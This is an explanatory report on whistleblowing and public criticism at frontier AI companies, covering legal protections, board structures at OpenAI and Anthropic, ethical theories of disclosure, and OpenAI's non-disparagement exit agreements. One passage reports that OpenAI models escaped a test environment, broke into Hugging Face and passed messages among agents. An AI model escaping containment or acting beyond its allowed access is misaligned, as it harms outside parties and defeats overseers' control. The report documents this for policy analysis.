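# Whistleblowing and public criticism inside AI companies: norms, legal protections and how boards respond

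## Who raises concerns inside AI companies, and to whom

Engineers, safety researchers and board members at companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have all disclosed dangers or misconduct there through whistleblowing or public criticism. Most of these companies are frontier developers, the handful of firms that train the most capable AI models: OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Legal protection against dismissal is patchy and depends on what people report and whom they tell.

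*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that has just trained a model better than any of its competitors' models. A routine internal safety test shows that a user can, with a little effort, trick the model into planning and carrying out cyberattacks. The testers think these attacks would cripple critical infrastructure and do tens of millions of dollars of damage. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its own staff believe anyone could get around, and misdescribes the test results in public. Writing in mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold doubted that an employee fired for confidentially reporting the real results to a government agency would have any legal remedy, because it was far from certain that the company had broken a law.

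California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, is aimed at this kind of situation, but it would not clearly protect the employee. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), the whistleblower lawyers Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg write that the Act protects people who report a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. Damage in the tens of millions is far below that threshold. After losing the job, the employee would have to argue that an attack on a hospital network, for example, could hurt enough people to qualify.

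### What counts as whistleblowing

*Organizational dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) gives the standard academic definition of whistleblowing, which is the disclosure by current or former members of an organisation of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control, to people or organisations "that may be able to effect action". The practice need not be illegal, so the definition is wider than many statutes. The recipient must be someone who may be able to act, so the definition covers telling a manager but not complaining to a friend. An AI model can turn out to be dangerous even though nobody has behaved badly, so at an AI company whistleblowing means a current or former insider telling someone who may be able to act about wrongdoing or danger.

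Definitions of whistleblowing differ. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting* uses "internal reporting" for telling someone within the organisation and "external whistle blowing" for telling the press or a government agency. In *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters*, De Maria counts people as whistleblowers only if they suffer for the disclosure, so anyone the law fully protected from retaliation would not qualify. De Maria's distinction between whistleblowing by an individual and protest by a group is more useful. An open letter such as *A Right to Warn*, which 13 current and former AI company employees published in 2024, is closer to protest.

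News reports tend to call almost any insider who objects a "whistleblower", which blurs several different acts. One is internal dissent, in which an employee voices disagreement to colleagues or managers. In November 2026, Axios reported such dissent at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. Researchers at both companies reportedly feared that new internal models were becoming too powerful to use safely, and accused management of putting the race first.

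Public criticism is open disagreement with the company's conduct, and it need not reveal anything confidential. Jacob Coxon, who used to work at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the New York City Council in October 2026 that AI companies were being "extremely reckless given the stakes". The Jamaica Observer called Coxon a whistleblower in its headline, *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026), though such a general warning requires no secret information.

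Leaking means passing on confidential material without permission, usually anonymously. An engineer who tells a reporter the release date of an unannounced product is leaking but not whistleblowing, because the date isn't evidence of wrongdoing. Resigning in protest means leaving a job because of the company's conduct and saying so. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit in the autumn of 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that the company "has thrived by trial and error". His essay was also public criticism. One person can do two or three of these things, and the law may treat each differently.

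### Who can receive a concern

Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, sort recipients into three levels: the employer, the government, and everybody else.

The nearest recipient of a concern inside the company is a line manager, who can fix a small problem quickly but may have caused it. A safety team is more likely to understand the evidence but may lack the authority to act on it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone standing in for him decides whether to release the model (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The board is the only body above the chief executive.

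Within government, a regulator can investigate and, depending on its powers, demand documents or impose penalties. Sometimes the official who can help is not an AI regulator. California's Attorney General supervises charities, and a charity controls OpenAI, so that office meets regularly with OpenAI's directors and senior managers. It has no comparable ground to demand such meetings with Meta. A legislator can hold a hearing or change the law, but can rarely stop a product release.

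The remaining recipients are outside evaluators (independent groups that test companies' models), journalists and the public. An evaluator may understand a technical warning faster than any official would. But under the three-level scheme, an evaluator has the same legal position as a newspaper, because neither is the employer or the state. An employee could easily miss this when the evaluator's staff work in the same building.

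Whom an employee tells matters because, in the United States at least, the law gives less protection for going public than for reporting internally or to the government. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from May 2025, would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger that employees make internally or to appropriate government officials. Bullock and Arnold note that it would not cover disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. Wilson and colleagues explain that the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a whistleblower disclose trade secrets to a lawyer or a government official, or in a court filing under seal, but not to the press. EU and UK law gives more protection for going public, on strict conditions.

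The pattern is defensible because companies have a real interest in keeping technical secrets from competitors, and an official can keep a secret that a newspaper report would make public. But it conflicts with what some staff think works. Wilson and colleagues quote one AI employee from an anonymous survey who judged that for urgent concerns "anonymous disclosure to journalists might be the most effective approach". Another had never heard of any government channel and assumed that using one would breach a confidentiality agreement. These individual replies, from a survey whose full results were still to come, do not establish how common such views are, but they illustrate how the channel an employee considers most effective can be the one with the least legal protection.

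### Who governs the companies

If the chief executive dismisses a concern, it must go to someone who can overrule the chief executive. In an American company, that is normally the board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive. Whoever elects the directors can replace a board that does not act.

Since its restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them at any time. The Foundation held 26% of the shares when the restructuring closed, against roughly 27% for Microsoft, but its control comes from a special class of stock. Bracy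 (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, observes that the Foundation could sell the entire 26% and still control the board. Only the Foundation can appoint directors, but its power to remove them is not exclusive, as Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the restructuring, pointed out soon after it took effect.

On paper, OpenAI Group's directors can dismiss Altman, and the Foundation can replace those directors if they refuse, but the two boards have nearly the same members. The Foundation's board has eleven members, including Altman. According to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*, only two of them do not also sit on the company's board, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Both may attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers.

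Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee, the Foundation committee that oversees OpenAI's safety decisions. It is probably the most important body for someone inside the company who is worried about a model. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement that let the restructuring go ahead, the committee can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. When the company's directors decide safety questions, they must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests. Kolter testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that nobody had pushed back. Yet Not For Private Gain (2026), which reports the testimony, found no public evidence that the committee has any staff of its own, and its members are part-time. Without staff, they would depend heavily on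 what employees and managers chose to tell them.

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, became a listed company on 19 November 2026. Unusually, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the directors, in practice four of the seven, according to the listing prospectus (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the other three directors, so ordinary shareholders have almost no say. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the founders' share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in the group for 90 days.

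The Trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors, enough to dismiss the chief executive if all four seats are filled and their holders agree. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reports that one of those seats was empty in early October 2026. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Under the company charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties except where he had a conflict of interest, as he surely would in a vote on his own job. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

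An Anthropic employee looking for a director to approach might turn to the safety and risk committee, whose two members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report, adds that Daniela Amodei sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq's rules would normally reserve that committee for independent directors, but they exempt companies controlled by a single holder, as Anthropic is by the Trust.

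The other three companies have simpler structures, which give a dissenter less recourse. Google DeepMind is part of Google, so its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answers to Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Pichai answers to Alphabet's board, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the votes that elect it. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board and holds a majority of the votes, so he could replace directors who voted to dismiss him. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which Elon Musk runs and controls. None of the three has an outside body that chooses directors to serve a mission, as the OpenAI Foundation and the Long-Term Benefit Trust do. It is uncertain how much such a body helps in a crisis, given that OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and he returned within days.

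### Why AI differs from finance or aviation

Airline mechanics and bank employees also blow the whistle, and the laws that cover them are decades old. Aviation workers in the United States can report safety problems to their employer or the federal government, refuse work they reasonably believe violates regulations, and file a complaint within 90 days if they face retaliation. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock markets, has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2012.

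Both systems rely on a large body of rules, so the mechanic can cite a regulation. AI has few binding rules, which leaves its whistleblowers less protected because much whistleblower law covers only reports of a violation. Forty-four American states bar employers from firing people for disclosures in the public interest, but Wilson and colleagues found that courts have required the employee to name a specific statute that the employer broke. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act have begun to fill the gap. Anthropic's listing helps a little more, because staff of listed companies can use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law against retaliation, when what they report amounts to securities fraud. But rules are not sufficient. The official investigation into Boeing whistleblower John Barnett's complaint took nearly four years.

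Another difference is secrecy. Crash investigators can examine a wreck without the airline's permission. Outside evaluators test some AI models before release, but they generally see an unreleased model, or the logs of its tests, only where the company lets them. On 21 July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the chronology in Not For Private Gain's review, an OpenAI team had noticed the AI agents passing messages to one another as early as May, and on 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". Insiders had the evidence weeks before anyone else but misread it, which suggests that employees who see a danger may not always recognise it.

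Bullock and Arnold argue that often the only people able to identify a model's risks are those who helped build it. Government agencies have few specialists who could check what such a person tells them, so an official who receives a warning may have nobody to ask except the company.

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, which has become very valuable. Reuters put Anthropic's expected value at listing at $1.5 trillion. An employee who speaks up may therefore be risking far more than a salary, and directors and executives who own shares have a financial reason to prefer good news. Until the practice came to light in May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts, or else lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

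## Deciding whether a concern justifies speaking up

Philosophers often treat whistleblowing as needing justification because employees owe their employer some loyalty and many have promised to keep its secrets. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) discusses why it might be wrong "pro tanto", meaning wrong unless something weightier counts in its favour. The entry also discusses whether anyone can have a duty to blow the whistle when doing so has cost others their jobs and even their freedom.

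To compare the answers, suppose an AI company's published safety policy promises a four-week dangerous-capability test of whether a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Managers stop the test after nine days to keep a launch date that is now ten days away. Nothing alarming has turned up, but nobody knows what the other nineteen days would have shown. The draft release notes describe the testing as complete. The engineer who built the test has the test plan, the logs and a manager's message about the launch date.

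AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, lists an April 2025 case in which anonymous insiders told journalists that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days. They also said the company had tested earlier versions of the models, not the ones it released. AIWI did not ask OpenAI to confirm the account.

### De George: preventing harm

The philosopher Richard De George wrote the best-known test in the early 1980s, with the Ford Pinto in mind, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces the passage. An engineer may go public about a product's safety if:

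1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. the engineer has told their superiors; and
3. having got no satisfaction from them, the engineer has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

Going public becomes a duty only if the engineer also has:

4. documented evidence that would convince "a reasonable, impartial observer" that the engineer is right and the company wrong; and
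5. strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

De George wrote about harm that a product *will* do, and nobody knows whether this model will do any. If a small chance of a very large harm counts, as it surely should with biological weapons, the engineer is permitted to go public after taking the matter to the board. But the engineer probably has no duty to do so, because the documents would convince an impartial observer only that managers cut the test short, not that the model is dangerous. Bad press might also delay the launch without making anybody finish the test.

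Some engineering textbooks reject this distinction between permitted and required whistleblowing. *Whistle-blowing and morality* quotes one in which Martin and Schinzinger say that anyone who meets the conditions for permission also has "an obligation to whistleblow". The same article cites the code of the American National Society of Professional Engineers, whose first rule puts public safety ahead of duty to the employer. An engineer who accepts that code can't treat going public as optional.

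The philosopher Michael Davis makes the standard objection to De George in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*. He argues that the theory does not fit what whistleblowers do. De George's duty resembles the duty to rescue a stranger when the rescue requires little sacrifice, but whistleblowing usually requires a large one. Many admired whistleblowers exposed deceit that threatened nobody's safety, or spoke after the harm had happened. And whistleblowers so rarely prevent harm that hardly anyone could have strong evidence beforehand that they would succeed. De George's defenders reply that Davis misread both the theory and its main cases, including the Pinto and the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had advised against the launch.

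### Davis: avoiding complicity

Davis's alternative starts from the employee's own part in the wrong. On this "complicity theory", people must reveal what they know to the public, or to a suitable representative of it, when:

1. the information comes from their work for an organisation;
2. they belong to it voluntarily;
3. they believe that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing;
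4. they believe that their own work will contribute to the wrong if they stay silent;
5. they have good grounds for both beliefs; and
6. both beliefs are true.

The engineer now has a much stronger case, because telling the public that the company completed a test when it did not can count as the wrong, even without a biological attack. The engineer's work contributes to that wrong, since the unfinished test makes the release notes credible. If the managers had honestly judged nine days to be enough and had announced the change, there might be no serious wrong and therefore no duty to speak up.

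Critics object that the duty to speak should not depend on complicity. An engineer on an unrelated product who comes across the same message knows just as much about the test, and the public is in just as much danger, yet Davis's conditions give that engineer no duty to speak. The conditions also require the whistleblower's beliefs to be true. The engineer cannot check this in advance, so the requirement is more useful for judging a whistleblower afterwards than for deciding whether to become one.

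### Hirschman: leaving, objecting or staying loyal

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is not an ethical theory. Hirschman wanted to explain why some people leave a declining organisation ("exit") while others stay and complain ("voice"). On this account, people are more likely to choose voice when:

1. they will give up the certainty of leaving for the mere chance of an improvement;
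2. they think they have some influence over the organisation; and
3. they feel loyal to it, which makes leaving painful.

A skilled AI researcher can usually find another job quickly, which makes leaving tempting. Hirschman worried that the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, depriving the organisation of its best critics. If an engineer with concerns about a launch quietly moves to a competitor, the launch goes ahead with one fewer person who might have objected. Nor does leaving let the engineer escape a dangerous model, because it can harm people outside the company. Hirschman thought leaving in such cases made most sense as a public protest, followed by opposition from outside.

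An account of when people do speak up cannot settle when they should. Its central mechanism is also less reliable than it looks. Hirschman first treated exit (leaving) largely as something that weakens voice (speaking up), but he conceded in 1993 that mass departures from East Germany in 1989 had helped set off mass protests there. A wave of resignations from a safety team might likewise embolden those who remain.

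### How much evidence, and whom to tell first

De George and Davis disagree most sharply about what evidence of danger creates a duty to report. De George requires proof that would persuade a neutral outsider. Davis does not, but he requires the belief to be both justified and correct. Many whistleblower laws set a lower bar than either, because they protect someone whose belief was reasonable but mistaken. The engineer could therefore have legal protection for a report that neither philosopher would call a duty.

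The engineer can avoid some of this difficulty by making a narrower claim that can be proved from the logs, such as "The company promised 28 days of testing and ran nine." If the engineer also predicts that the model could help someone make a weapon, and the prediction turns out to be wrong, the company can use that mistake to discredit the true claim about testing.

The disagreement over internal channels is just as wide. De George requires the engineer to exhaust them before going public, but Davis does not. With ten days to the launch, the board may not meet in time. An EBSCO research guide reports that a common middle position is to start inside the company unless someone is in immediate danger or the employer could use the warning to remove or cover up evidence. De George also did not have to consider employees who would find it hard to exhaust internal channels because they have never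 heard of them. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former insiders, many of whom did not know, understand or trust their employer's reporting system.

Whistleblowers often behave roughly as De George recommends, though far from always. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Half of the whistleblowers first told someone inside the organisation, and at least 83% eventually told someone outside it. But all of these cases became public. If a manager fixed the problem after the first conversation, the case is unlikely to be on any list.

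A confidential report to a government agency falls between the two positions. De George was writing about going public, so his conditions do not clearly forbid the engineer from telling a regulator while waiting for the board. With a launch so close, this seems the most defensible course if a regulator can act within ten days.

### When a company breaks its own safety policy

The engineer's best evidence is that the company broke its own promise. People disagree about whether such a breach should count, ethically or legally.

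In 2025 a group advising California on AI policy published a draft report that discussed protecting people who disclose dangerous but lawful conduct. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in their *Whistleblower Protections Comments* on the draft, took it to suggest that the protection should apply only where the conduct also violated company policy. They strongly advised against this because a company could then reduce its exposure by promising less, so the law would discourage the strong safety policies it ought to encourage. If two companies each stopped testing a model after nine days, but only one had promised to test for longer, the danger would be the same, yet engineers at the other company would have no breach to report. Bullock and Arnold preferred the wording of the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

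There is still a good argument for treating a breach of company policy as a reason to speak up. Because AI has so few binding rules, a company's own policy may be the only written standard that applies, and a breach is far easier to prove than a danger. OpenAI already accepts this principle for concerns raised internally, since its Raising Concerns Policy covers issues about company policies as well as AI safety and the law.

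Bullock and Arnold object to making a breach *necessary* for protection. Making it one of several sufficient grounds is much less harmful, although a company would still gain a little by promising less. SB 53 limits that incentive by requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, but developers can write the framework vaguely. A trivial breach, such as filing a form late, should not justify going public under any of these theories. A breach should count when the broken rule was meant to control a serious risk, as the four-week test was.

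### The case for restraint

Companies and security officials have reasons for wanting staff to keep quiet, and some of them are good.

The most familiar reason not to speak up is that leaking trade secrets could help a competitor with lower safety standards. Bullock and Arnold propose a secure government hotline or office for AI disclosures, which would protect companies' secrets and help officials act. The engineer may not need to reveal any secret, since a competitor couldn't learn how to build a model from the length of a test.

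Security-sensitive detail is a more serious problem. If the test had found a way to make the model explain how to produce a pathogen, publishing the evidence would reveal the method. The closest parallel is the disclosure of state secrets. In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, Delmas (2015) describes this as a form of "political vigilantism" but thinks it can be justified if the whistleblower acts within suitable constraints and exposes something the public ought to know and deliberate about. A private company has a weaker claim to secrecy than an elected government, but disclosing a dangerous method is equally dangerous whoever owns it. The engineer should therefore withhold the method from journalists even when there is a good case for telling them about the test.

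Another worry is that one confident person may be wrong. Suppose ten engineers see the shortened test, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that disaster is imminent and going to the press. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. When any member of a group can act alone, the most alarmed member decides for everyone, a problem the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse.

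The calculation is a strong reason to compare notes before doing anything irreversible, but a much weaker reason to stay silent, because a mistaken report to a manager or regulator does limited damage and someone can check it. Colleagues' errors are also rarely independent, so ten people who each wait for someone else to speak can all be wrong. AIWI points insiders to Third Opinion, a service where they can clarify a concern anonymously before deciding what to do.

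Finally, disclosure can make staff less candid. Safety work depends on people writing down half-formed doubts, and they may stop if they expect to read them in a newspaper. Companies may also respond by monitoring their staff. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team gave a custom version of ChatGPT access to internal messages, email and documents, and used it to work out which employees could have seen leaked information. But candour is already lacking. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study in which AI workers kept their safety concerns to themselves for fear of damaging their reputations. The risk to candour is a convincing reason not to dump colleagues' private messages online, but a much weaker reason not to report a decision that managers made.

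### What speaking up costs and achieves

Estimates of how often whistleblowers face retaliation vary widely, mostly because researchers have counted different people. In the 2011 National Business Ethics Survey of American workers, as summarised by CFA Institute, 22% of those who had reported wrongdoing said they experienced retaliation. In Beri and Baker's 30 cases, 57–67% of whistleblowers did, with the range allowing for unclear records. Whistleblowing harmed the person's career in 43–57% of those cases and helped it in 17–30%. Four of the 30 received death threats.

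Most workplace reports never become news, so the survey is probably a better guide to the risk of making an ordinary complaint. The case studies are more relevant to someone about to publicly accuse a powerful company, though they exaggerate the danger if retaliation helped make those cases famous.

The best-known evidence on what whistleblowers achieve comes from finance. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds, drawn from shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 against American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They excluded suits that looked frivolous and read about 800 news items per case to find out who first exposed each alleged fraud. Management or the board revealed 64. Of the other 152, employees exposed 26, or 17%, more than any other group. Auditors exposed 16 and the Securities and Exchange Commission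 ten.

Dyck and colleagues are strict about whom they credit with exposing a fraud. They don't count Sherron Watkins, whom the press called the Enron whistleblower, because they found that the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal had started the story. Their method also necessarily misses frauds that were never discovered.

Dyck and colleagues looked more closely at 27 employee cases, one more than in their main count. The whistleblower stayed anonymous in ten. In 82% of the other 17, the employee was fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed. The 82% figure, which advocates often quote, represents 14 cases, and one executive appears in the list more than once, so it is not a reliable estimate of the odds facing an AI engineer.

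Their findings on incentives matter more for AI policy. Under the federal False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can collect 15–30% of the money it recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where such rewards are often available, against 14% in other industries. Protection from dismissal had no visible effect. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act strengthened it in 2002, the share of detected frauds that employees exposed went from 18% to 13%. The later period included only five employee cases, too few to show a real fall, but there is no sign of a rise.

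Beri and Baker conclude that an AI whistleblower office should pay rewards, perhaps above the 10–30% of penalties that American financial regulators offer, because AI insiders may be giving up unusually well-paid careers. But such rewards are a share of a penalty, and the shortened test our engineer has found may not lead to a fine.

There is little evidence from the technology industry. AIWI has published six cases of named whistleblowers, and the outcomes differ widely. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla, and AIWI says his reports contributed to the recall of two million vehicles. He won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but was still unemployed when AIWI published the account in 2026. Shane Jones warned that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures. Microsoft updated some of its safety features, and Jones still worked there.

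AIWI reports that all six cases had an impact on the company, but it counts greater public scrutiny as an impact, and it chose the six from more than 70 cases it had found. A fairer picture would also include people who spoke up and changed nothing. With Coventry University, AIWI has designed an anonymous survey of staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI about what concerns they could raise and what stops them. The survey could reach some people who spoke up without effect, but staff who volunteer for it may be unusually worried or unusually unhappy with their employer.

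## Checking what an employee has signed

Much of what a company can do in response to an employee who speaks up depends on the contracts that employee has signed. Employees of AI companies usually sign a confidentiality agreement when they join and accept equity terms with each award of shares. The company may also offer them a severance agreement when they leave. The same promise can bind an employee who talks to a journalist but have no force when that employee talks to a government agency.

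| Document | When people usually sign it | What it forbids | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | On joining | Revealing the company's non-public information | Dismissal, a court order, damages |
| Non-disparagement agreement | On leaving, sometimes on joining | Criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts | Damages, or whatever the company gave in return for the promise |
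| Equity terms | With each award | Selling without the company's consent, if it is private; some terms add conditions for leavers | The shares, or the chance to sell them |
| Severance agreement | On leaving | Suing over past events; it often contains a non-disparagement agreement too | Repayment of the severance money |
| Arbitration clause | On joining, and sometimes again on leaving | Taking a dispute with the company to court | A judge will usually halt the lawsuit and send the dispute to an arbitrator |

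The confidentiality agreement is the broadest restriction, and it covers more than trade secret law does. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* defines a trade secret as information that a company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret and that has economic value because it is secret. An employee who wrongly discloses one can face a lawsuit or criminal charges. The length of a safety test probably isn't a trade secret, but the confidentiality agreement would still cover it.

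To win damages for such a breach, the company would normally have to prove that the disclosure caused it a loss, though it would not need that proof to dismiss an employee. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reports that OpenAI parted ways in the autumn of 2026 with three researchers who, the company said, had violated its rules for handling sensitive information.

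An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator, usually behind closed doors and with little chance of appeal. It does not stop anyone from speaking, but it means a company that punishes a whistleblower may never have to defend itself in open court. The clause binds only the people who agreed to it, so a government agency can still investigate. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also voids advance agreements to arbitrate retaliation claims under that Act, a protection that became useful to Anthropic's staff when the company listed its shares.

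### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI's equity terms required anyone who left to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days or lose all their vested equity, which OpenAI held in share-like units. A new recruit could easily have thought this harmless, because a release of claims is normally just a promise not to sue over past events.

The document that departing employees received went much further, as Kelsey Piper's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024) revealed on the news site Vox on 17 May. It forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed, and it included an arbitration clause. The secrecy term helps explain why the practice lasted so long, since people who signed could not warn those who left after them.

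Departing OpenAI employees who signed got only the equity they had already earned. That was a legal weakness, because a contract normally requires each side to give something new. OpenAI could have argued that the equity had always been conditional on signing a release, but it would then have had to explain why a "release" included a lifelong ban on criticism.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign because he wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI, although he was not yet sure what he would say. He had joined the company as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned two years later because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence, AI that is generally smarter than humans. TIME puts the equity he risked at about $2 million, which by his own estimate was about 85% of his family's net worth.

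His refusal left him with fewer restrictions than his former colleagues, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied. He could call OpenAI reckless but not publish internal evidence for it. The Right to Warn letter, which he helped organise that June, contained few specific allegations, and Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggests that such agreements are one possible explanation. Another is that the signatories had few specific incidents to report. Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right, and that uncertainty is a drawback of broad secrecy terms for the company as well as its critics.

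Kelsey Piper's second report for Vox, published on 22 May, used hundreds of pages of leaked documents to show how OpenAI got departing employees to sign. In two cases the company gave them seven days, although its own equity terms allowed 60. When one asked for two more weeks to review the agreement, a representative replied that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". The seven-day deadline may have been lawful, because California requires employers to give employees at least five business days to consult a lawyer about a separation agreement. However, federal law gives workers aged 40 or over at least 21 days to consider giving up age-discrimination claims.

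One former employee hired a lawyer and still refused. OpenAI then stopped saying that it could cancel his units and told him instead that he would be excluded from future "tender events", the occasional sales at which staff of a private company can turn their shares into cash. Someone excluded from all of them would own equity worth millions on paper but might wait years to sell any of it. OpenAI could therefore put almost as much pressure on leavers without cancelling their units.

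The day after the first report, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, even if people refused to sign. He apologised for the cancellation provision and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

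The leaked documents make both accounts harder to accept. Kwon had signed a separation letter that stated the 60-day condition in plain language. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that held staff equity, which let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested units to zero "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company". Altman may not have read every clause, and he may not have known how staff were using them. But he was responsible for the papers, and OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses had got there without his knowledge.

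In a message to former employees on 23 May, which CNBC (2024) saw, OpenAI said it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not the person had signed. It also said it would stop enforcing non-disparagement terms and non-solicitation terms, which typically stop leavers from recruiting their old colleagues. If the company's account is right, Kokotajlo never lost the equity he had been willing to give up.

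The release excluded mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the former employee, so Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees. Senior people seem most likely to have had the bargaining power to get a mutual agreement, so some of the best-informed critics may still have been bound.

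Outsiders struggled to check how many former staff OpenAI had released from their non-disparagement agreements. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post that listed former staff, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, but only five had publicly reported their release. Most people have no reason to announce a release, so the low number is weak evidence that OpenAI had left anyone out. The list included people in senior roles at the American and British government AI safety institutes and at Apollo Research, which tests AI models. If any of them had signed, the public was relying on their judgement of OpenAI while a contract forbade them to criticise it.

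The promise on tender events was vaguer. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work" and that it did not expect this to change. That covers people who join a competitor but does not mention those who refuse to sign or who criticise the company.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

On 1 July 2024 a group of OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleging "systemic violations" of federal law. A letter to Altman from Senator Warren's office (2024) quotes their four main points. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements:

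1. banned disparagement without an exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC;
2. required the company's consent before anyone gave confidential information to federal authorities;
3. made employees keep the agreements secret, although the agreements themselves broke securities law; and
4. made employees give up the payments that Congress had created to encourage reporting.

The second allegation is the most serious for safety, because employees who must ask the company's permission before reporting it to the government have to tell the company about the report in advance.

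The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to act even though OpenAI was already changing its contracts, because they thought other AI companies would otherwise see little risk in copying the old ones. Their claims were allegations, and the SEC investigates in private. On 31 July, OpenAI told a group of senators that it had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees. On its face, that was broader than the May release, which made an exception for mutual agreements.

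### Anthropic's severance terms

The OpenAI story led people to ask whether Anthropic, which has a more cautious reputation, had done anything similar. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months, confirmed that it had. He had signed a secret non-disparagement agreement in exchange for a cash payment. He had no equity for the company to threaten and saw "nothing shady" in the offer, but later felt that he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered turning down the money.

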